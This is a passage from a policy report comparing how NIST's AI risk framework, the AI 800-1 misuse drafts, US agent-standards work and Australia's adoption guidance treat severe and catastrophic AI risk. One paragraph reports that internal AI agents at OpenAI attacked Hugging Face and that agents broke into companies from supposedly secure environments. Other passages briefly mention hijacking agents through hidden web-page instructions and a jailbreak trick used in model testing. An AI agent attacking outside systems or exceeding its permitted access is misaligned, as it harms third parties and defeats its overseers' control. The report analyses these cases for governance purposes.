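| Measure all identified risks, not just the "most significant" | Largely adopted, starting with the most significant |
| Plan responses to all identified risks | Not adopted; covers risks "deemed high priority" |

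The outcome in the last row matters for long-tail risks. A company could give a disaster low priority because it is unlikely, and would then not need a plan for it under that outcome.

In its comments on the August draft, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) mostly discussed definitions, the framework's audience, interactions between AI systems, and the environmental impact of AI. The advice to stop did not come from CSET. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, also commented on the draft. It praised NIST for recommending the ability to shut down misbehaving systems and asked for a discussion of alignment. NIST did not add one to the section on safety.

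Avanade's comments are the clearest evidence of a company's view, and Avanade did not ask NIST to remove anything about severe risk. It said that priorities come from measuring risks, not from deciding how much risk to tolerate. In version 1.0, NIST moved the advice to stop from the section on risk tolerance to one on setting priorities. Avanade also warned that businesses using the March draft might reduce risks to their own assets "rather than risks to users or the general public". That is the same concern as in the earlier disaster example, though one consultancy can't represent the whole industry.

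### Why the passage disappeared

NIST recorded no reason for dropping the catastrophic-risk passage in March 2022. The wish for wide uptake could have contributed, since companies might be reluctant to follow a guide suggesting their products could cause catastrophes. But three months earlier, NIST had promised "broadly adoptable" guidance and warned about catastrophic risks in the same paragraph of its concept paper, so it had not seen the two as incompatible then.

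A better-supported explanation is that NIST didn't know how to turn the warning into practical advice. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett and colleagues report that NIST was open to addressing catastrophic risks but said it needed guidance that organisations could act on. They also thought NIST might lack the staff and money to write it. Their account is second-hand, but they had taken part in the process and had no obvious reason to excuse the omission.

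Barrett and colleagues tried to solve the problem by drafting the guidance themselves. They proposed a scale for rating possible harm, adapted from NIST's existing guide to risk assessment, with a list of factors that could make the consequences catastrophic for society. Their criteria show some concern for uptake, since they looked for advice that was easy to use, fitted companies' existing procedures and would not impose "unreasonable cost burdens". In their case, the wish for uptake led to more detail on severe risk.

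### What the advice asks of a user

NIST advises organisations to stop when a catastrophic risk is present, but it does not define such a risk or say how likely a catastrophe must be. If any possibility counted, nobody could run AI software in a nuclear power station, however small the chance of an accident. Requiring a high probability would exclude most long-tail risks. NIST leaves each organisation to set a "reasonable" tolerance where no law or industry rule does so.

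Two companies might each estimate a 1-in-10,000 chance per year that their model will help somebody start a deadly epidemic. One stops because it tolerates a chance of at most 1 in a million, while the other carries on because it tolerates up to 1 in 1,000. Both could plausibly say they had followed the framework, even though their products are equally dangerous.

The advice is also outside the framework's 72 outcomes, in the introductory part. The nearest outcomes are less demanding. Under them, an organisation should determine whether development or deployment should proceed, and should have a way to deactivate systems that behave inconsistently with their intended use. The March draft included the stronger outcome that "Benefits of the AI system outweigh the risks", ideally in the judgement of independent experts. No outcome in version 1.0 specifies that the benefits must outweigh the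 risks.

An auditor could still check whether a company has written down its risk tolerance, recorded the decision to proceed and tested its off switch, and could compare the remaining risk with the stated tolerance. These checks could show that a company ignored its own limits, but not that the limits were too lax.

Rare harms are a further difficulty. Under the measure function, a company should document any risks that it will not or cannot measure. This is better than leaving them out, but a company could write that it has no way to measure the chance of an epidemic and still release the model. For risks that are hard to assess, the framework suggests only that the company consider ways of tracking them.

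The framework covers third-party harm unevenly. Several outcomes involve consulting affected communities or telling them about incidents. But the outcome on documenting remaining risks mentions only end users and the organisations that acquire a system, which leaves out people such as a pedestrian in the path of a delivery robot.

NIST has made no strong claims about the framework's results. In version 1.0 it put off evaluating the framework's effectiveness and said it would work with others to develop ways to do so. The framework may have made companies more careful, but no one has measured whether its advice has ever caused one to stop.

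### The generative AI profile

In October 2023 President Biden ordered NIST to write a generative AI companion to the framework. NIST released a draft in April 2024 and the final version that July. The companion is a profile, which applies the framework's outcomes to one type of technology. NIST's web page *AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) says the profile helps organisations identify the distinctive risks of generative AI and proposes actions they can take to manage those risks in line with "their goals and priorities".

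Both versions cover the risk that AI could help people obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The April draft called this risk "CBRN Information" and defined it as easier access to harmful information about such weapons and other dangerous biological materials. In July NIST renamed it "CBRN Information or Capabilities" and broadened the definition to include help with design. This addition matters because a model might suggest a new toxin that no website describes. The final definition also covers dangerous materials and agents in general, not just biological ones.

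NIST left open whether language models make biological attacks easier to plan. The final version cited research in which the models gave people little help beyond what they could find with a search engine. That research tested models from 2023 and early 2024, which were much less capable than current ones.

The profile is more practical than the main framework. In the final version, NIST recommends that before developing highly capable models, developers prepare a plan to test them for dangerous weapons and hacking capabilities. It also recommends a plan to halt development or deployment if a system poses an unacceptable risk. An auditor could ask to see both plans. But the company still decides which risks are unacceptable, so the profile doesn't fix the main weakness of the 2023 advice.

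Between April and July, NIST cut the suggested actions in the profile from more than 400 to just over 200. A shorter list is easier to follow, so the cut may well have been meant to increase uptake. But NIST broadened the definition of the weapons risk at the same time, so the cut looks more like an effort to make the whole document manageable than a retreat from severe risk. NIST's AI Safety Institute was also working on separate guidance about dangerous capabilities.

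A Texas law in force since January 2026 lets a company that substantially complies with the profile avoid liability for some violations it discovers through an internal review. Changes to the profile could therefore affect companies' liability, even though NIST cannot require anyone to follow it.

### The AI Action Plan

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the Trump administration told NIST to revise the framework and remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. It justified the change on political grounds rather than as a way to increase adoption, arguing in a section on free speech and American values that AI systems should be free from ideological bias.

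In a separate section of the plan, the administration did make an argument about adoption, complaining that large organisations were slow to adopt AI partly because of distrust and a lack of clear standards for governance and risk. If anything, that is a reason for more guidance on risk.

The framework's history also suggests a political motive. Under President Biden, NIST appealed to trust and innovation but still included material on diversity and the environment, so that appeal can hardly explain by itself why a later administration wanted such material removed. A defender of the instruction could say that a framework without contested political language would appeal to more companies, but the administration did not give this reason.

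Following the instruction literally would remove little from the core of version 1.0, which never mentions misinformation or climate change. The core does have a category on prioritizing workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility when managing AI risks, and an outcome on the environmental impact of training and managing AI models, a subject CSET had asked NIST to cover. The generative AI profile would lose more if NIST applied the instruction there too, because one of its 12 risks concerns information integrity.

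These deletions could weaken protection against some third-party harms. NIST argued for diverse teams partly on the grounds that they notice problems others miss. A wheelchair user, for example, may be more likely to ask whether a delivery robot will block a ramp. False information can also hurt people who have never used the system that produced it. But the instruction doesn't change the advice to stop when catastrophic risks are present, and the administration also called in the plan for evaluations of whether advanced AI could help people make weapons or carry out cyberattacks.

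NIST seems to have been slow to carry out the instruction. In August 2026, a year after the plan, it was still publishing the framework online as *AI RMF 1.0*, with the 2023 statement of purpose. Under NIST's numbering system, a minor revision would have become version 1.1, which suggests that NIST had not formally revised the framework. The statement of purpose can't show whether NIST edited other passages, because it mentions none of the targeted subjects.

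### A profile for critical infrastructure

NIST is also working on a profile for trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. Its *Super intelligence* page, last updated in September 2026, lists a concept note for the profile. The note is weak evidence of what the final profile will recommend, because the framework's own concept paper came out 13 months before the finished text, and NIST left the paper's passage on catastrophic risk out of the next draft.

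The subject gives NIST a good opportunity to make the advice to stop more precise. It is very hard to set one threshold for every use of AI, but in a profile for electricity companies, NIST could define a catastrophic outage by how many homes lose power and for how long. It could then recommend a maximum probability for such an outage, which would go beyond anything in the Cybersecurity Framework.

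The framework's treatment of severe risk is weak evidence against the idea that adoption arguments shift a standard's content. NIST wanted people to trust and use AI, yet it added advice to stop dangerous systems. The evidence on long-tail risk is inconclusive, because NIST left out the concept paper's passage on rare events and never restored it or explained the omission. Since 2025, the threat to the provisions on third-party harm has been political.

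## United States guidance on dangerous capabilities and AI agents, 2024 to 2026

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework left each company to decide which risks were catastrophic. In July 2024 its new AI Safety Institute published more specific draft advice, AI 800-1, for companies that build the most powerful models. A second draft six months later covered severe risks in much more detail but was less firm about when to stop. NIST does not seem to have finished it. By 2026 the institute had a new name and was leading an initiative to get people to adopt AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own.

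### The first draft of AI 800-1

The July draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), covers the risk that somebody will deliberately use a model to cause harm. Its examples include weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. It leaves out accidents, bias and false information. The draft applies to large, general-purpose models that are good, or could easily become good, at tasks that seriously threaten security or public health.

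The draft has seven objectives. Suppose a company is planning a model that will be unusually good at biology. It would:

1. List who might misuse the model and how, and estimate its abilities from those of similar models.
2. Decide how much risk it would accept.
3. Protect the model from thieves.
4. Test the model, partly with a *red team*, a group that tries to get around its safeguards.
5. Release the model only if the risk was within the company's limit.
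6. Watch for misuse after the release.
7. Publish what it had found and done.

The institute admitted that much of this was hard. A test can show that a model can explain how to grow a virus, but a terrorist would also need a laboratory, materials and some way of spreading it. Information about such weapons is often secret, and few AI companies employ people who understand them.

### What changed in January 2025

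The second draft, the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), kept seven objectives but changed much of the advice under them:

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on risk | Set an unacceptable level for each threat | Match safeguards to each dangerous capability, and consider the company's risk tolerance |
| Red teams | Use outside experts who are "meaningfully independent" | Consider independence when choosing the team |
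| Release, if the risk is too high | Modify, delay or cancel it | Modify or delay it |
| Development, if no safeguard is good enough | It may be right not to develop the model "at all" | It may be right to delay development |
| Outside scrutiny | Report to independent people who can hold the company to account | Share information with other developers, customers and suppliers |
| Risk of theft | Adjust or halt development until the risk is under control | Largely the same |
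| Biological, chemical and cyber risks | Listed among the possible misuses | A long appendix on biological and chemical risks, and another on cyberattacks |

The first five changes made the advice less demanding. Removing the practice on setting limits is clearly a substantive change by ANSI's test. Suppose tests show the biology model could help a student make a dangerous virus, and its safeguards fail once in 50 attempts. The company would compare the risk with a limit it had already set under the July draft, but under the January draft it would only have to explain why it thought the safeguards were adequate, which is easier to do when a profitable release is weeks away.

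The July limits were also fairly loose. Each company set its own, and the institute suggested adjusting them when circumstances changed, for instance if the model's expected benefits increased.

The change in outside scrutiny may matter as much. In July, the institute wanted companies to report regularly to people who could, for example, disclose failings publicly. In January, it said the purpose of sharing information was to advance the science of AI safety. Other developers and customers could learn a lot from such reports but would have less reason to expose the company that sends them. Both drafts recommend public transparency reports, so the January version kept some outside scrutiny.

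The January draft covers severe risk in far more detail than the July version. Its appendix on biological and chemical misuse takes up 16 pages, more than all the objectives and practices in July. One scenario is the release of a known disease that could start a pandemic. The appendix distinguishes between a lone attacker with little training, a scientist with a doctorate and an organised group, because a model might help each in different ways. It also suggests that companies consider accidents by researchers who lack safety training, as well as deliberate misuse. A developer would find this much more useful than a one-line mention of biological weapons.

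### Marginal risk

The January draft applies only to *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to what people can already do with other tools. The institute had already told companies in the July draft to compare a model with the alternatives, but in January it made this comparison part of the scope. The idea is sensible, because keeping a model off the market does little good if a criminal can get the same help from a textbook.

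But those alternatives include existing AI models, so the baseline rises with every release. To use invented numbers, if the chance of a biological attack is 1 in 10,000 per year and each new model raises it by 10%, the chance after ten models is about 2.6 in 10,000. Each company could truthfully say that its own model had added only a little. For a severe risk, somebody also has to track the total, and the main text doesn't assign that job to any company.

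### The recorded reasons

NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) says the institute revised the draft "to improve usability" and to take account of comments from more than 70 experts. NIST said the appendices were meant to make the advice more actionable. It also wanted the guidance to suit developers of open models, which anyone can download, and to cover other companies in the supply chain, such as cloud providers. It did not mention removing the limits on risk, the option to cancel a release or the reports to independent people.

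At least one commenter, the trade group Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), recommended changes explicitly to improve the "utility and adoption" of the practices. "Adoption" here means uptake of the guidance. SIIA wanted the institute to label practices "aspirational" where no technical guidance existed. The January draft contains a similar caveat in a footnote, which states that some objectives may be difficult to achieve fully with current science and that, in such cases, the practices may serve mainly to make progress towards them.

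Industry and AI safety advocates both influenced the guidance. The AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development, reports that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stronger AI safety rules, welcomes several changes in line with its own earlier feedback. The Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for additions, including an incident-reporting mechanism and coverage of misuse that spreads through networks of AI systems.

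The difficulty of measuring risk could explain the loss of the limits at least as well as the wish to encourage adoption could. A company can test whether a model gives correct advice on growing a virus, but it can hardly calculate the chance that somebody will use that advice to kill people. Tying safeguards to capabilities is therefore more practical than tying them to a level of risk. Anthropic and OpenAI had already built their own safety policies around dangerous capabilities. But the difficulty of measuring risk doesn't explain why the word "canceled" disappeared, since a company can cancel a release without measuring anything precisely.

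A change of government can't explain the softer wording either, because the institute released the second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office.

The change of government may explain why NIST published no final version. On his first day in office, President Trump revoked Biden's 2023 order on AI, which both drafts had relied on. NIST still took comments until 15 March. A note added to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024), a company blog post, describes the guidance as an active initiative in August 2025. That is weak evidence of continued work, and an unfinished draft can stay listed as active for years.

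### The institute's new name and mandate

In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. The two mandates compare as follows:

| Subject | AI Safety Institute | Center for AI Standards and Innovation |
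|---|---|---|
| Guidance | How to test and manage risks to safety, security and trustworthiness | How to measure and improve the security of AI, with help for industry in writing voluntary standards |
| Testing | Advanced models, by agreement with their developers | The same, with a focus on "demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with other countries' AI safety institutes | Assess foreign AI systems and oppose burdensome foreign regulation |

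The mandate still covered severe risks such as a biological attack, which could kill a very large number of people. The emphasis on demonstrable risks disadvantages long-tail risks, because events that have never happened are hard to demonstrate. The new examples did not include loss of control over an AI system.

The old institute was already concerned with deployment. Biden's order had called for guidelines to help developers test their models "to enable deployment of safe, secure, and trustworthy systems".

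A second renaming followed in September 2026, when Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI". Researchers usually use *superintelligence* for systems far more capable than people, but the order did not change the subject of the government's work. *USG Policy for the use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, keeps the legal definition of AI and replaces only the name. The centre is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

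### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

In February 2026, before that order, the centre launched an initiative on AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* points out that agents could already work alone for hours, write code, manage emails and shop. NIST warned that innovators might face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" unless people could rely on agents and connect them to other software.

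This argument is about adoption of the technology. Like the White House's 2012 argument about privacy and trust, it could justify strict standards but is strongest for harms that users notice. For example, if an agent breaks into a stranger's computer while doing its job well, its owner may never find out.

The initiative has three pillars, which NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes in more detail:

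- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines. It also wants the United States to lead in international standards bodies.
- **Open protocols.** NIST works to remove obstacles to shared rules that let agents from different companies exchange information.
- **Research.** NIST studies how to establish an agent's identity and what it has permission to do, and develops tests of agents' security.

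The centre had already asked the public for information on agent security, with a deadline in March. The request mainly covered attackers, such as someone who hides instructions on a web page to hijack an agent that reads it. It also covered agents that cause harm without an attacker, because they pursue goals their developers didn't intend. This second topic was the initiative's closest link to the loss of control that worries many AI researchers.

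The centre planned to hold sessions from April on what was preventing particular sectors from adopting AI. It meant to use the results to guide "concrete projects to spur confident adoption". Hospitals and banks that attended would probably mention harms to themselves and their customers. But nobody had a particular reason to raise harms to outsiders, because the sessions were about barriers to adoption and outsiders weren't deciding whether to adopt AI.

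*OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's internal agents attacked an outside company, the model-sharing website Hugging Face. It also reports that agents from both OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked into companies from internal environments that were supposed to be secure. In February 2026, NIST had promised agents that could work "securely on behalf of its users". That goal hardly covers attacks on other companies by agents that do not yet have users.

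### What has come out since

Some later guidance does address that problem. In October 2026 NIST and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, with the National Security Agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate highly capable agents. The practices apply especially to agents that are unreleased or have reduced safeguards, according to *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026). The timing suggests that the summer's attacks had some influence.

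NIST also published a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. The report covers attacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunctions and unintended actions (NIST, *Workshop on SI Incident Management*, 2026). Future work may include new resources for model developers. A week later, NIST (2026) released a draft catalogue of attacks on AI agents and defences against them, with comments due by 18 December.

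Sorting this work by its main purpose gives the following picture:

| Work | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Shared protocols for agents | Deployment-readiness |
| Sessions on barriers to adoption | Deployment-readiness |
| Identity and permissions | Deployment-readiness and security against attackers |
| Request for information on agent security | Security against attackers, with some attention to agents' own misbehaviour |
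| Draft catalogue of attacks, November 2026 | Security against attackers |
| Workshop report, November 2026 | Security against attackers, misuse and malfunctions |
| Incident practices, October 2026 | Partly severe risk |

None of the work announced in February was mainly about severe risk, but some of it could help address it. For example, better security would make it harder for an attacker to hijack an agent that controls part of an electricity grid and cause a huge blackout. The work on identity could also help investigators find out which agent caused the damage when several could have done so.

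### Measuring dangerous help

The best evidence that severe risk remained part of NIST's standards work came on 24 November 2026, when NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a draft, SP 2400-801, with comments due by 22 February. *Uplift* is the extra ability people gain from using a model.

In a hypothetical uplift study, researchers ask 200 beginners to carry out a harmless laboratory procedure that requires much the same skills as making a biological weapon. Half may use a model and half may use only the internet. If 20 people succeed with the model and 5 without it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. The second draft of AI 800-1 says such studies are sometimes the only way to get a directly meaningful measure, since people and models often share a task in ways that are hard to separate.

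Judging by NIST's numbering, the new draft may be a successor to AI 800-1. NIST's earlier catalogue of attacks on AI was AI 100-2 and the new one is SP 2400-102, so by the same pattern AI 800-1 would become SP 2400-801. But the new draft's title covers only measurement, whereas AI 800-1 also advised companies on what to do with the results. A company could follow an excellent measurement method, find a large uplift and still release the model.

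The centre has also tested models itself. In September 2025 it reported that the most secure DeepSeek model it tested complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models used for comparison. DeepSeek is a Chinese company. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, says the risk teams at the American and British institutes treat a major AI-assisted terrorist attack as a credible concern.

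The public now learns much less about this testing. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that Congress started asking why in August. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and it had no permanent head. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a new NIST service that grades models' performance in selected areas. The grades will help buyers compare products, which is useful for adoption, but they don't replace reports on the models' dangers.

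### Access before release and export controls

The government had also begun to deal with powerful models in other ways. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, which Lawfare published in October 2026, describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

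This goes well beyond AI 800-1, whose strongest advice was that a company might cancel a release or not develop a model. Developers faced no legal penalty for ignoring that advice, whereas Anthropic had no option to ignore the Commerce Department. The action also makes the new framework less voluntary than it sounds, because a company that refuses access may worry about what the department will do next.

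However, the public can't tell how well these measures address severe risk. Hiscott and colleagues report that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most capable models but decided not to release it. There may be good reasons to keep some of it secret, such as not telling terrorists which requests the testers tried. But outsiders can't check whether an unpublished threshold is sensible, or whether officials apply it equally to every company. Smaller developers and foreign governments can't borrow from it either.

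A check 30 days before release would also miss some of the danger. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were internal, and a thief could steal a model months before its launch. AI 800-1 covered theft during development, and the October practices cover incidents during training and evaluation, but neither is binding. In September Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but according to the Associated Press, his administration had not said how it would monitor them.

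Control of the testing has also been moving towards the White House. In October, Reuters relayed a report that three senior officials of the centre would move there (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). The Associated Press reported that critics feared political interference with the results, while others thought the centre might gain influence and money.

The government still works on severe risk, but much of that work has moved from published advice to private testing and direct intervention. Some remains in NIST's public guidance, as the draft on uplift shows. The strictest measures are now stronger than anything in AI 800-1, but the public knows less about what they require.

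This case does not settle whether promoting standards as aids to adoption weakens their treatment of severe risk. AI 800-1 became more detailed but less strict. A trade association had asked for changes to increase uptake, but NIST gave no reason for weakening the advice on limits and cancellation. The agent initiative fits the idea that adoption arguments favour deployment-readiness, since NIST presented the two together when it announced the initiative. But the initiative had no earlier draft from which NIST could have removed severe risk, and NIST was still working on severe risk elsewhere.

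## Australia's replacement of its AI safety standard with adoption guidance

Australia's government replaced its Voluntary AI Safety Standard with the Guidance for AI Adoption in October 2025, four months after the US removed the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Institute. The new guidance is less demanding about testing AI systems before use, but it covers severe harm in more detail than the old standard did, even though its title no longer mentions safety.

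### The 2024 standard and the proposed law

The government published the standard on 5 September 2024. It had ten groups of requirements, called guardrails, for every organisation that builds or uses AI. Most of the advice was for *deployers*, organisations that use AI to provide a product or service. The government promised more guidance for developers in the next version.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources expected its *Voluntary AI Safety Standard* (2024) to support broader use of AI, and cited a projection that AI and automation would contribute A$170 billion to A$600 billion to the economy. The standard also stated that "its main purpose is to protect the safety of people and their rights". The department aligned the requirements with international standards and NIST's AI framework.

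On the same day, the government proposed ten compulsory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. The first nine closely matched the voluntary ones. The tenth voluntary guardrail was about consulting the people affected, whereas the tenth compulsory one would have required conformity assessments. The voluntary standard therefore gave companies a preview of the proposed law, as the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Introduction to the standard* acknowledged.

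The government also justified the law partly as a way to increase adoption. *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, said that low public trust was slowing adoption and that suitable regulation would "support innovation and increase adoption". It added that earlier consultations had found broad agreement that voluntary commitments were not enough to prevent harm. Its three options were to amend existing laws sector by sector, pass a framework law, or pass a new AI Act.

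At least one industry group, the Australian Information Industry Association, supported the compulsory guardrails. The association had sat on the government's temporary expert group. AIIA (2024) urged ministers to adopt the guardrails swiftly, before the next election if possible, and said the proposal "supports AI adoption across the Australian economy". *Taking responsibility* (Ornelas, Gordon and Mellis, 2024) reports that the government had published 275 submissions on the plan by 17 October.

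### Six practices in two versions

The government's National AI Centre published the new guidance on 21 October 2025. It has six practices: decide who is accountable, understand impacts, manage risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. There are two versions:

- **Foundations** is a ten-page guide for organisations that are starting to use AI. It lists 30 actions, 13 for getting started and 17 as next steps.
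- **Implementation Practices** is for governance professionals and technical experts. It has 74 numbered practices, many with several parts, and 11 of them are for developers only.

The old standard had 116 numbered requirements, which the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *The 10 guardrails* sets out in full. To adopt it completely, an organisation had to adopt all ten guardrails, whereas readers of Foundations "don't need to implement everything at once".

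The adoption argument also became more prominent. The National AI Centre's *Guidance for AI Adoption* (2025) promises that organisations with good governance can "more confidently experiment and take risks with new AI-powered initiatives". It still prioritises preventing harm to people but, unlike the standard it replaced, does not call their safety its main purpose.

### What happened to the 116 requirements

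The drop from 116 to 74 overstates the loss because the old standard repeated some requirements. For example, documenting test results was a requirement under both guardrail 4 and guardrail 9. The National AI Centre maintains that Implementation Practices incorporates all the old requirements, and provides a table matching old clauses to new ones.

That table is unreliable. For eight of the old requirements it gives only clause numbers that don't exist in the new text, and it sends two more to an introductory section on record-keeping that isn't there. Most of the eight are probably numbering errors, since similar content appears elsewhere. A comparison of the wording gives a better picture:

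| 2024 guardrail (number of requirements) | Main 2025 practice | Kept or merged | Weakened or dropped | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Accountability (21) | 1 | Named owners, policies, training, resources | Regular review of AI policies | Developers' obligations to organisations that use their models |
| 2. Risk management (12) | 3 | Risk limits, assessment of each system | Controls "as soon as is practical" | Reports of serious incidents |
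| 3. Data and security (14) | 5 | Privacy, data sources, usage rights | A record of cybersecurity measures for each system | Monitoring for leaks of personal data |
| 4. Testing and monitoring (15) | 5 | Tests, sign-off, monitoring | Pass marks for each harm, full test reports, independent auditors | Tests of general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities |
| 5. Human control (8) | 1 and 6 | Oversight, training | Little | Ways to pause and retire systems |
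| 6. Informing people (12) | 4 | Explanations suited to the audience | A firm requirement to disclose AI use | Openness about unexpected uses of general-purpose AI |
| 7. Challenges (5) | 2 | Complaints, responses, a person in charge | Little | Appeal mechanisms built by developers |
| 8. Supply chain (5) | 1 and 4 | Information from developers, contracts | Telling suppliers the expected use | Results of tests for dangerous capabilities |
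| 9. Records (8) | 4 | A register of AI systems | Periodic review of each system's goals | Details of a model's origin and updates |
| 10. Affected people and fairness (16) | 2 | Consultation, checks for bias | Separate goals for diversity and inclusion | Looking for newly affected groups |

### Testing before deployment

The largest loss is in testing. Under the 2024 standard, an organisation had to write measurable criteria for each harm it had identified, specify the threshold at which the harm counted as controlled, and justify its choice. It then had to test the system against all the criteria, using data not used in training, and ensure it met them before deployment.

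Implementation Practices still calls for clear acceptance criteria and testing, but the criteria only have to "reflect" the intended use, context and potential risks. The person accountable for the system then authorises deployment and records a rationale "based on test results", but the text does not require the system to have passed.

Suppose an employer wants software that shortlists job applicants, and requires it to shortlist qualified women at no less than 95% of the rate for qualified men. In testing, it reaches only 80%. The 2024 standard would require the employer to fix the software before using it, but the new guidance would let a manager approve it anyway and write that staff will review the rejections. This is a substantive change by ANSI's test, and most of the people it affects are third parties, since applicants don't choose the software.

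Foundations is even looser, telling organisations to decide how they "might" test a system to ensure that it performs the way they want. Shortlisting software could do what an employer wants and still treat job applicants unfairly, although a separate action on assessing impacts should reveal this.

Independent checks also became weaker. The 2024 standard called for auditors with the necessary independence and expertise, and advised against letting a system's developers lead its audit. The new text keeps audits for systems that need them but drops those conditions. It does add an independent review of test methods and results for general-purpose AI and some higher-risk uses, though the reviewers may come from inside the organisation.

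### Challenges, supply chains and records

The new guidance preserved much more of the standard's provisions for people who want to challenge an AI system. Implementation Practices keeps the process for raising concerns and getting a response, and still requires somebody to oversee complaints. It also asks developers to build in ways for people to understand, contest and appeal decisions. Even Foundations lists a complaints channel among its first steps and tells organisations to make sure they can remedy problems.

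The new guidance expands what developers should disclose but reduces what deployers should report to their suppliers. In both texts, developers should give deployers as much information as possible about a system's limits, test results and known risks, while protecting commercial secrets. The new text adds information about general-purpose systems, including their training data, for researchers and regulators as well as customers. The old standard required deployers to report faults, bias and their expected use of the system. Under the new guidance, they should share as much as possible about faults and bias while protecting commercial secrets, and expected use is no longer included.

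The centre also removed nine boxes of advice on what to agree with suppliers, even though it reports requests for more guidance on buying AI. Some of that advice remains in other clauses, such as one about asking suppliers for their test methods and results.

Both texts call for a register of every AI system, with its purpose, risks and test results. The old standard also called for version control and for monitoring logs that an auditor could check. The centre's table maps these two requirements to the missing section, and Implementation Practices has no equivalent of either. Losing the logs matters more than losing version control, because logs help uncover incidents.

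### The cost of not using AI

The 2024 standard warned organisations not to let AI's potential benefits lead them to overlook its harms. The new guidance omits this warning and asks organisations to evaluate "the consequence of not deploying the AI system" alongside each risk.

This is a sensible question for a hospital, because patients may die if it turns down software that finds tumours early. But the clause doesn't specify whose consequences count. The employer with the shortlisting software could weigh its own slower hiring against unfair rejections that harm applicants.

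The new guidance also gives organisations more ways to respond to a risk. Under the old standard, they were to put controls in place as soon as practical after identifying a risk. Now they write a plan to reduce, avoid, transfer or accept it.

### Severe harm

The 2024 guardrails contained nothing specific about weapons or large-scale cyberattacks. For general-purpose AI, the standard called for adversarial testing such as red teaming, but its examples of risks were intellectual property disputes and consumers being manipulated or misinformed.

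The 2025 text goes further. Its introduction describes a chatbot that could "autonomously hack into critical systems", and it notes that even the developers of the most advanced models don't fully understand them. Several new practices address such dangers:

- Developers of general-purpose AI should evaluate its safety in ways that scale with its capabilities. The examples include tests for hacking ability and for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
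- They should share risk assessments, particularly of dangerous capabilities, with customers, researchers and regulators.
- Developers should have ways to intervene against systemic risks, such as pausing a system or restricting its access to tools.
- All organisations should report serious incidents to regulators, the public or both within a reasonable time.

These are real additions, but the weapons tests are only examples, and the text sets no level of danger at which a developer should stop. Each organisation decides which risks are unacceptable, as it does under NIST's framework.

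The additions also apply to few Australian businesses, because most of those that use AI are deployers. Foundations includes no tests for weapons risks, and it asks organisations to investigate incidents but not to report them externally. It does still advise every organisation to stress-test its systems against deliberate attempts to break them. The longer Implementation Practices dropped this safeguard for deployers and mentions red teaming only as an example for developers of general-purpose AI.

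The most likely reason for the new material is that the government had promised in 2024 to cover developers next. There is no sign that the wish to encourage adoption prompted it or held it back.

### Did industry ask for this?

The government rewrote the standard to increase its uptake. In a summary of consultations in 2024 and 2025, the National AI Centre reports that most industry stakeholders wanted more accessible, actionable and streamlined guidance, particularly for small and medium-sized businesses. More than 160 organisations took part in consultations on Implementation Practices, according to the centre's *Acknowledgements*.

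The centre also cited the 2025 Responsible AI Index, a survey in which 78% of respondents agreed with statements about ethical AI but only 29% had put the relevant practices in place. Confidence had fallen among organisations with 20 to 99 employees. This is decent evidence that smaller organisations were struggling, but it doesn't show that the length of the standard was the cause. They may have lacked staff or had more urgent things to do.

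Many professionals welcomed the guidance. The Actuaries Institute's *Understanding Australia's AI6* supports it as a way for leaders in different sectors to become fluent in AI governance. The law firm Maddocks calls it a more accessible framework that is easy to implement. By the earlier formula, *n* × *r*, a short guide that thousands of small businesses follow could prevent more harm than a long standard they don't read.

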